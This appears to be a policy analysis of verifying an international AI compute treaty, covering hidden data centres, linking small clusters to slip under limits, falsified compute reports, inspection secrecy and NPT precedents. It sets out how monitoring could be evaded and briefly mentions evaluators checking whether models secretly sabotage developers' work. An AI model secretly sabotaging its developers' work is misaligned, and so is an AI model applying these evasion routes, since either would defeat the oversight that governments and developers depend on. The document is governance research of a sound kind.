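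The best evidence for a breaking point near 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

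False alarms would matter as much as missed data centres. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads, and somebody would have to investigate each one. Inspectors could narrow the list by checking which buildings also use an unusual amount of power.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If a government did, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could not be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe their analysis of concealment as very uncertain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, also acknowledges that a well-hidden site with strong secrecy would be hard to detect through inspections and satellite images. *Could Underwater Data Centers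 Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater would be feasible only under demanding conditions, particularly if governments combined several methods of detection.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

Inspectors can also trace chips to the buildings that house them. Epoch AI has tried both approaches with public sources. Its researchers use permits, company documents and satellite images to identify large data centres. Some are easy to spot. TechSpot reports that the researchers could watch xAI connect gas turbines for its Colossus 2 site near Memphis, even though the company had put the turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

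According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this effort located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The share is low partly because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's researchers acknowledging that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

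Ownership is easier to establish than location. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

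A million chips in one place would need about a gigawatt of power, so no government could plausibly hide them together. But the illustrative violator in the first section needed only 10,000 chips, or one in every 2,000 of the world's frontier chips, to finish a forbidden run in 117 days. An audit that accounted for 99.9 per cent of those frontier chips would still miss twice as many as the violator used.

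A chip may be missing even if its owner is known. Governments can order companies to hand over their hardware, and public ownership records would not show the transfer. Under an agreement between the United States and China, an American analyst who knows that a Chinese company bought 50,000 chips would still have to find out where they are.

### Would a covert project leak?

Scher and colleagues think a large covert project would be hard to hide because it would leave so many records and witnesses. Governments can obtain sales records that Epoch AI cannot, require owners to report their clusters, and interview the technicians who install cooling and electrical equipment. Even a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier at some stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centres also need many other specialised components, whose suppliers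 keep records too.

This argument is strongest when a company is hiding chips from its own government, which can search premises, question staff and pose as a buyer to catch smugglers. A government that runs the covert project would control most of those powers and could falsify the results. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that domestic searches may not give other countries enough assurance. Foreign intelligence, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers would have to provide the rest.

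The MIRI draft counts on whistleblowers for clusters of every size. Its reasoning is that even a carefully compartmentalised project involves many people, any of whom might talk. A simple calculation shows when that is likely to work. If a project employs n people and each has a probability q of disclosing it in a given year, the chance of at least one disclosure within t years is

1 − (1 − q)^(nt).

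In the first section's example, the other parties needed 62 days from their first suspicion to stop a training run that would have finished on day 147, so a disclosure had to reach them by day 85. Suppose each employee has a 0.5 per cent chance of disclosing the project in a year (this is not a measured rate). A project with 200 employees would then have a 21 per cent chance of being exposed in time, and one with 20 employees would have about a 2 per cent chance.

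A leak becomes more likely if the project takes longer to prepare. If the same 200 people had spent two years hiding chips before training began, the chance of a leak during those two years would be 87 per cent. This supports MIRI's argument about large projects that start from nothing, but it is less reassuring about a government that waits until it has everything in place and then decides to cheat. The formula also treats each person's decision as independent, whereas a government would choose people it trusted and might threaten them all. A leak would also expose the project only if someone believed the whistleblower.

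Published work offers little guidance on the real probabilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 verification mechanisms, some aimed at covert projects, but it weighs their costs and benefits only informally. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining methods. Scher and colleagues also find it hard to predict how well their measures would work.

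A timetable in the MIRI draft's appendix is the closest thing to an estimate of speed. It lists targets alongside the time a cluster of each size would need to complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP, at the training speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100-equivalents | Target for registering clusters of this size | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | day 1 | 3 hours |
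| 10,000 | day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | year 2 | 2 years |

For clusters of 10,000 or fewer, authorities would register each size just before it could complete a forbidden run. That leaves almost no margin, and two hidden clusters working together would need only half the time. These registration times are also targets for a search in which most owners cooperate, and nobody has tested them against a government that doesn't. The draft requires parties to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. Owners would have a legal duty to report by then, but judging by the last row, Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to spend much longer looking for those who failed to.

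MIRI's case that hidden data centres can be detected is convincing for a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents and plausible for one of 10,000, where physical signs and human sources reinforce each other. Below that size, the agreement would depend mainly on records and informants, and there is no good evidence of how often these would reveal a site. As training requires fewer chips, a violator will be able to use a facility in this smaller range.

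### Why distance makes training difficult

A violator could also divide a training run among several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across a few large data centres from training across many small ones. Technology companies might link large sites because no single location can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Satellites could see all of these sites, so the main risk is legal. If a treaty caps the computing speed of each facility, as the draft by Miotti and colleagues caps each cluster, a developer could exceed the cap by linking several compliant facilities. Many small sites would also be hard to detect.

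The obstacle to both is communication. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every batch, each group calculates a small correction to every parameter, and all the groups must average their corrections before continuing. This is quick inside a data centre, where links carry 400 gigabits per second or more, but a typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, exchanging one set of corrections over such a connection would take about eight days. Training requires some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

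Researchers have reduced this burden in several ways. With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps before averaging its results with the others. In its developers' tests, sites could go as many as 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500. Other methods round the corrections to fewer digits, send only the most important ones, or let the chips keep working while data is in transit.

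Splitting training across sites wastes computation, because the copies of the model trained at separate sites diverge and averaging them undoes some of the training. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a run at one site. Epoch AI acknowledges that this extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments.

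### What public projects have achieved

By the end of 2025, the largest publicly known training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest frontier models needed. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Covenant-72B, which followed in 2026, has 72 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the chips in that project spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, so slow connections were no longer the main constraint. The company Pluralis says it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. Cards like these could fall outside an agreement that tracks only specialised AI chips.

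Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier training has recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. It uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as a comparison. At its peak, that network could have completed a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to match an earlier generation of frontier models but not the current one.

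Distributed training threatens an agreement with a low compute ceiling sooner than one with a high ceiling. Several public projects have already entered the range in which the MIRI draft requires inspectors' consent. The most powerful active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was running at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed, it would pass the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in 13 days. It would take three and a half years to reach the 10^26 FLOP in the first section's example, and 35 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP ceiling in the drafts by Miotti and Aguirre.

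A government training a model covertly could choose its sites and staff, so it would not depend on strangers who may disconnect at any moment, as these public projects do. But it could not advertise for volunteers, so it would have to acquire and operate every chip itself.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the most pessimistic view, that continued progress could make frontier training physically undetectable within a decade. For that to happen, distributed training methods would have to keep working at far larger scales than anyone has tried. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says it is unclear whether they can keep up with the frontier. But a violator who only wants to exceed a fixed limit doesn't need to match the frontier.

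### One cluster of 16 H100s

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. At about 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and 40 per cent utilisation (the share of the rated speed that training actually achieves), one such cluster performs

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second,

or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. This is a fifth of the forbidden amount, so the cluster would need roughly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues arrive at two years because they assume a less precise number format, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50 per cent utilisation.

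Neither duration is attractive to a developer today. Epoch AI considers training runs longer than about nine months uneconomic, partly because later runs with better chips and methods can overtake them. In nine months the cluster would complete 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well short of the ceiling. An agreement that slowed the improvement of chips and methods would make longer runs more worthwhile, but inspectors would have five years to hear about the project.

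The draft's cluster size limit of 16 fits its cap on training new models reasonably well, but it gives much less protection against further training of existing models, which the draft forbids above 10^23 FLOP. One permitted cluster, too small to require a declaration, could reach that amount in six months, or in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

Linking clusters undermines both limits. Rahman, who himself works at MIRI, simulated training across separate sites that each stayed within the 16-chip limit. He found that together they could pass the draft's forbidden threshold of 10^24 within two years, even over slow internet connections, and he concludes that the draft needs amending. His model extrapolates from published experiments. Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, so reproducing the largest frontier runs this way would remain very expensive.

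### Measures against hidden and divided projects

Governments could first ask owners to declare their chips before any limit takes effect. Scher and colleagues believe that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, and they want authorities to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement enters into force. An owner who expects no restrictions has little reason to lie, and a chip is harder to remove without explanation once its location is recorded. Long negotiations would undermine this approach, because a government could use the time between the announcement and the declaration to hide hardware.

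Other parties could check a declaration against sites they had found independently. If an intelligence service had located 200 clusters and the register listed 190 of them, the register would be missing about 5 per cent of the clusters the service can find. The missing share of all clusters would probably be higher, since the service is less likely to have found deliberately hidden sites.

Paying small owners to cooperate may work better than searching for their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips, or let owners house them in a monitored facility, use them remotely and receive cheaper electricity. These incentives would reduce the number of small clusters that inspectors have to investigate, but they would not persuade a state that had deliberately hidden chips.

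Chips that escaped the first declaration could remain a problem even as they wear out. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock shrinks if its owner cannot replace them. But suppose that each year a third of the chips fail and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three. The stock could then do twice as much each year as it could the year before. A hidden stock becomes less dangerous only if the agreement also slows algorithmic progress.

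Rewards for whistleblowers could raise the probability that any one person comes forward. In the earlier example with 200 employees, doubling that probability to 1 per cent a year would raise the chance of a timely disclosure from 21 to 37 per cent. With 20 employees, it would rise only from about 2 to 5 per cent. Money alone may not produce even these gains in a country where informants risk prison and their families cannot leave, so the offer would need to include asylum. Large rewards would also attract false claims, which would take up inspectors' time. Even so, rewards are cheap and are one of the few measures whose usefulness doesn't depend on the physical size of the site.

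Lowering the cluster limit is less promising. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible future limit, which would double the time a single cluster needs to reach any threshold. It would achieve little against linked sites. If the loss of efficiency follows the pattern described above, a violator would need twice as many sites but only about 14 per cent more compute. The authorities would also have to register many more laboratories and small firms, and they already expect to need two years to find clusters of 16 H100-equivalents.

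A rule that counts linked sites together addresses the loophole more directly. The MIRI draft already forbids owners from networking small clusters into a larger one or breaking up a large one to escape the limit. Rahman would add a registration threshold based on memory, because memory limits how large a model each site can train. He also recommends tracking chips and using forensic accounting to trace purchases to a single buyer. Cloud companies would need a similar rule, since a customer can stay below each company's reporting threshold by renting from several. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a report to the authorities. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that checking customers' identities and monitoring what the chips are doing could together reveal such splitting, but describes work on this as preliminary.

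For facilities that inspectors already monitor, Scher and Thiergart favour a variant of the slow cables mentioned earlier. Operators could connect a group of 128 chips with fast cables but give the group only a very slow link to the outside, so that it could not train with other groups. Scher and Thiergart think this could be done with small changes to existing equipment. The method requires access to the site, so it cannot prevent training at undeclared sites.

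Inspectors who found one of the linked sites would still struggle to prove a violation. A room with 16 H100s would be legal under the MIRI draft, and Rahman warns that a regulator might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger operation. To have grounds to stop the project, inspectors would need evidence from elsewhere, such as common ownership, data traffic between sites or a witness.

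## False compute reports and inspections that reveal secrets

A state could cheat without hiding its chips or scattering them across many sites. It could put them in a declared data centre, let inspectors in, and lie about what the chips are doing. To catch the lie, inspectors would have to examine the computations closely, which would reveal commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

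### Reporting what the chips are for

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to improving capabilities and how much to other work. The proposal is meant for companies that want to slow down together, but a treaty that let data centres keep running would need similar reports.

The company would first log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research, the log would also include the code and datasets. For work by a finished model, it would include the model's name, the amount of text processed and, unless the customer has a no-retention arrangement, a transcript.

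Next, the company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and using existing models to help with either. The table shows Dean and Larsen's example of a company before and after it shifts compute to other work.

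| Use of the company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Total counted as capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers, otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

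The figures are illustrative, but the first column is plausible. Anthropic uses about a quarter of its compute for paying customers and the rest for research and training, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*.

The reports cover research as well as training because methods would otherwise keep improving, which is also why the MIRI draft restricts research. Eli Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) adds that these improvements could cause a burst of progress when training resumes, and that other countries could steal the unused methods.

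A company's compute report depends heavily on where the company draws the line between the categories. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that advances capabilities. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be the simplest rule and the hardest to game. But companies would then have no way to spend their remaining compute on safety, so Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated definition. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that vague accounting rules can undermine any law based on a compute threshold.

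The company would publish its shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category were misclassified, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 per cent of the time, though readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

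Outside auditors would then check the report. Lifland says they must establish that the compute they can see follows the claimed split and that the company has no other compute. Published claims are a poor substitute for such an audit. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from the public documents of 12 AI developers and could directly verify only 21 per cent of them with the information released alongside them.

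Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal liability, for example by requiring companies to include their compute reports in their financial disclosures. Executives might still lie, or not know what their staff were doing. But a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a strong reason to check them. Liability works much less well between states, since no court can hold a government to account in the same way.

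### What an error of 6 per cent would leave undetected

Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even during a slowdown, but nobody has yet carried out such an audit.

The summary doesn't specify what the 6 per cent is a percentage of. It most naturally means six percentage points of total compute, since the reports express everything as a share of that total. But it could mean 6 per cent of the compute reported as capabilities work, which would be much less.

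If a company with a million H100-equivalents reports a capabilities share of 20 per cent, the true share on the first reading could be 26 per cent, and the undetected part would equal 60,000 chips. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in under 20 days. On the second reading, the undetected part would equal 12,000 chips, which would need about 98 days. Even 12,000 chips is more than the 10,000 hidden chips in the first section's example.

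For a slowdown, an error of this size might be tolerable. If the company claimed to have cut its share from 66 to 20 per cent and the true figure was 26, it would still have made most of the cut. The error matters more under the 15 per cent cap that Dean and Larsen consider, because six extra points would mean 40 per cent more capabilities work than the cap allows. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They think a year is probably too little to prevent disaster and would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

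Enforcing a ban on a single training run requires an absolute limit on undetected compute, which an error measured as a percentage of total compute doesn't provide. If a company doubles its stock of chips, the amount of undetected compute also doubles at the same percentage error, while better training methods reduce the compute needed for a forbidden run.

Reallocation is also easy to reverse, because the chips stay where they are. Suppose the same company returned to 66 per cent the day after a report. The additional 460,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days, long before the next report was due. Catching this would require continuous monitoring.

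### Checks at a declared data centre

Governments would therefore want evidence that doesn't come from the owner of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three use technical devices: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses. Their scheme applies to work on thousands of chips over several months, so it would not cover the smallest clusters in the MIRI draft.

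**Records kept by the chips.** Many chips already have security features that control which software runs at startup and shield a job from other users of the machine. Baker and colleagues suggest building on these features so that a chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis. This method could eventually have the smallest margin of error, but both sides would have to trust the chip. The Chinese government would worry about what an American designer had built into it, while the US government would worry that its Chinese owner had since tampered with it. Older chips might need to be replaced.

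A network tap, a device on the cables between chips, could compare the traffic on those cables with what the chips' owner had declared. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware around the chips.

**Power measurement.** Inspectors could estimate how much power the declared jobs should use and compare that with the meter reading. If a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 MW and its declared jobs account for only 8 MW, about 2,000 chips are running undeclared work. But if the estimate can be off by 10 per cent, inspectors could not tell 1,000 misused chips from an estimation error. Baker and colleagues list predicting power use from a description of the work as an open research problem.

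**Rerunning declared work.** Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces of a declared job and check whether they get the same result. This tests whether the owner described the work truthfully, whereas a power meter is better at revealing work the owner left out. The reruns need a separate computer that both sides trust. Inspectors would also have to allow for small differences, because the same calculation doesn't always give exactly the same result on AI chips.

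Inspectors on site can guard the measuring devices, question staff and notice equipment that isn't on the plans. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes are the layers of verification that governments could set up soonest.

AI companies have begun to accept limited scrutiny by outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic published its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it would embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI agreed to a four-month pilot in which six specialists from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, will look for signs that its models secretly sabotage their developers' work. OpenAI may withhold material for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых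 аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. OpenAI may also have confidential evidence removed from the published reports, but it cannot suppress conclusions merely because they are unfavourable.

These arrangements could become compulsory in the United States. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would embed evaluators in leading laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Amodei wants a law modelled on bank supervision that would let the authorities stop the training or release of models above certain capability levels, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). But placing American evaluators in the country's own companies would do little to reassure Beijing.

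The next table shows how developed each check was by late 2026. It includes FlashProve, a cryptographic prototype that Anthropic's researchers built with outside collaborators and released in November (Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026)).

| Check | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company reports of compute use | In use at Anthropic; Dean and Larsen's audit only proposed |
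| Records kept by chips | Basic security features common; use for treaty verification still a research problem |
| Network taps | Proposed designs |
| Power measurement | Meters exist; the analysis that would expose a false report does not |
| Repetition of declared work | Methods proposed; not ready for use against a state |
| Cryptographic proof of which model gave a reply | Prototype |
| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Established in other fields; no international inspectors for AI |

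David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that, because verification tools are unfinished, a treaty that paused training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. He says that he is not an expert, but his reasoning fits the evidence. Inspectors can easily see that a building is switched off, but it is much harder for them to tell whether thousands of running chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model.

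Using several checks helps most if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss a violation half the time, and do so independently, all three miss it only one time in eight. But if all three rely on the same false list of chips, they may all miss the same violation. Similarly, whistleblowing and interviews both depend on staff, so a government that picks a small and loyal team weakens both. Every check that needs access to the site stops if the host expels the inspectors.

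### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would have needed inspections, which could also be used for spying. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. An August 2026 article in the American security policy publication War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

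Seismologists could not have settled how many inspections were needed, because the answer depends on how much cheating a government fears and how much it would mind missing it. Suppose instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. If a cheating state stood to gain as much from success as it would lose from exposure, seven inspections would be just enough to deter it, but three would not. If there were only one secret test, the chances would fall to 3 and 7 per cent, and neither three nor seven inspections would deter the state.

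### What inspectors would learn

The same article considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare all training runs above a set size. The agreement would be modest, warning each side of the other's progress without capping it. Checking a declaration would still require collecting information on how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. A foreign inspector could use this information to learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

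The article draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to the fact that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other's secrets. This problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Vaynman and Volpe compare missiles with biotechnology. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside, so inspecting them exposes little else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many unrelated trade secrets. AI data centres fall between the two because the building is as visible as a silo, but the same chips can serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next.

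Dean and Larsen's log includes code and datasets because an auditor cannot judge whether a research job improves capabilities without knowing what it does. But code and datasets are among the things a competitor would most like to steal. Even the published shares could reveal to rivals that a large training run had begun, because they would show a sudden rise in capabilities work.

Better technology doesn't remove the conflict. Satellites and automated analysis let states learn more without entering a building, but they also let them extract more secrets from the data inspectors collect. From a series of simple compliance reports, an analyst might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could also keep the data and analyse it years later with stronger AI. If the inspected state limits access for that reason, the other side has more doubt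 about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement there can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

This argument depends on both sides wanting an agreement. A state that expects to gain a lasting lead has no reason to give its rival warning, even if the inspections protect its secrets well.

### Releasing only the result

The proposed solution is for a machine to examine the secret data and report to inspectors only whether the state has complied. War on the Rocks calls the required property "filterability", meaning that the compliance result can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what the machine collected, kept and passed on.

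One design published by MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, uses taps to record the traffic between chips and an isolated computing environment to check that traffic against the declared work. The environment releases only a report, in a format agreed by the inspectors and the inspected state. The inspectors rely on the environment to report accurately, and the state relies on it to reveal nothing else. Neither has to trust the other's digital chips, because the design repeats calculations on separate equipment, compares the results and physically monitors the hardware. The only parts that both must trust are analogue components simple enough to inspect.

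Cryptography might later replace some of that repetition. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. FlashProve uses one to show that a particular model produced a particular reply, while keeping the model's weights secret. Help Net Security reports that its makers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters, and that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. Producing a proof takes far more computation, about 72 times the normal amount per chip, or 94 times under heavy load. At the lower figure, proving every reply from 100,000 chips would take another 7.2 million chips, more than a third of the world's frontier chips. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7 per cent, so proving a random sample might be practical.

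FlashProve covers only single replies, so it does not show that a data centre has trained nothing forbidden. For that, inspectors would also need to know what every chip was doing the rest of the time. FlashProve also comes with no guarantee that the mathematical paper, the formally checked protocol and the working program match exactly. A state with skilled cryptographers would look for differences between them.

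Nobody has shown that any such system would hold up against a state. Baker and colleagues found a plausible remedy for every technical problem they identified, but they expect a determined party could get around the chip-based, network and sensor layers until much more research is done. War on the Rocks calls filterability against a state "conjecture". A government has years to study the equipment, may control the factories that make parts of it, and needs to find only one weakness. A flaw in the sealed environment could also let a rival obtain the inspected state's most valuable models.

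A bare result is also least useful when the system reports a mismatch, because the other parties need to know whether it found a violation or a fault, and that usually means looking at the data it was built to conceal. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every technical fault as cheating. If they dismissed faults too readily, a cheat could pass off a real violation as another malfunction. If inspectors checked 500 sites every month and 1 per cent of the checks raised a false alarm, there would be 60 false alarms a year. If each took 27 days to resolve, as confirmation did in the first section's example, four or five investigations would be open at any time.

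The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing a little more, until they can tell whether the mismatch came from an error or deliberate cheating. The equipment would also need testing beforehand to learn what kinds of false alarm it produces. Even with such a procedure, an inspecting state might exaggerate an alarm to get at another state's secrets. An innocent state might also refuse the last step to protect its own, and its refusal would look the same as a guilty state's.

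## Nuclear inspection in North Korea and Iran after withdrawal and war

A state can end all inspections under an agreement by leaving it, and a war can end them even if no state leaves. Both have happened under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through safeguards, under which members declare their nuclear material and plants, and inspectors measure, seal and film them. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty the next month. Iran is still a member, but inspectors have not seen its enrichment plants since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

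### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and inspections began in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the plutonium North Korea declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had produced more than it admitted. Inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to store waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the notice in June, shortly before the required three-month notice period ended.

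The dispute then moved to a small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors wanted to know whether the fuel inside was the reactor's first load, because North Korea could have extracted plutonium from an earlier load. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel so hastily that the inspectors could no longer find out.

Under a deal that October, North Korea froze its reactors and related plants, and the United States promised to arrange the supply of modern power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the freeze, but they never finished checking the 1992 declaration. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that finishing would take three to four years, and North Korea would not discuss the work.

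The deal collapsed after US officials said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The consortium supplying North Korea with fuel oil under the deal suspended deliveries, and North Korea announced that it would end the freeze. Between 22 and 24 December it cut the seals on the reactor, the spent fuel pond and the reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day.

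Article X of the treaty requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave one day's notice. In its statement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2003), it claimed a "special status" because it had only suspended its 1993 withdrawal, which implies that most of the notice period had already run. The other members never agreed on whether that was valid. The IAEA could not settle the question because it is not a party to the treaty.

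In February 2003 the IAEA's board referred North Korea's case to the UN Security Council, which expressed "concern" in April. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

For the timing condition from the first section, detection and confirmation took no time, because North Korea announced its actions. Other governments then had three years and nine months before the nuclear test, about nine times as long as the illustrative AI breakout of 147 days. They spent much of that time on talks, and in September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear programme. After the test, it let inspectors return in 2007 to seal five facilities, then ended their access again in 2009. Faster detection would have changed little, because governments had no response that was both acceptable to them and strong enough to stop North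 Korea.

### What a state keeps when it leaves

The NPT allows its members to run reactors and reprocess fuel, provided inspectors can check the work. North Korea took about seven years to build the Yongbyon reactor, from 1979 to 1986. It began building the reprocessing plant in about 1987, after it joined the treaty. When it expelled the inspectors, the reactor and the plant were already built, the spent fuel was in the storage pond, and North Korea said it would restart the reactor within one or two months.

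A state that leaves a treaty may already have the equipment to make what the treaty forbids. Its breakout time then covers only the last step, whereas a state starting from nothing must build the equipment first. The NPT does not require a departing member to return anything, and the standard IAEA safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. A valid withdrawal therefore ends the inspectors' rights under that agreement and lets the state keep its equipment.

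Declared data centres would create the same problem. In the first section's example, a member that left without notice finished a forbidden run on its 100,000 declared H100-equivalents in 12 days. A state that first had to buy the chips and build a data centre might need years. An agreement that allows large facilities to keep operating therefore leaves the members that have them able to break out quickly, and relies on them not to do so.

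### What the 2015 agreement with Iran covered

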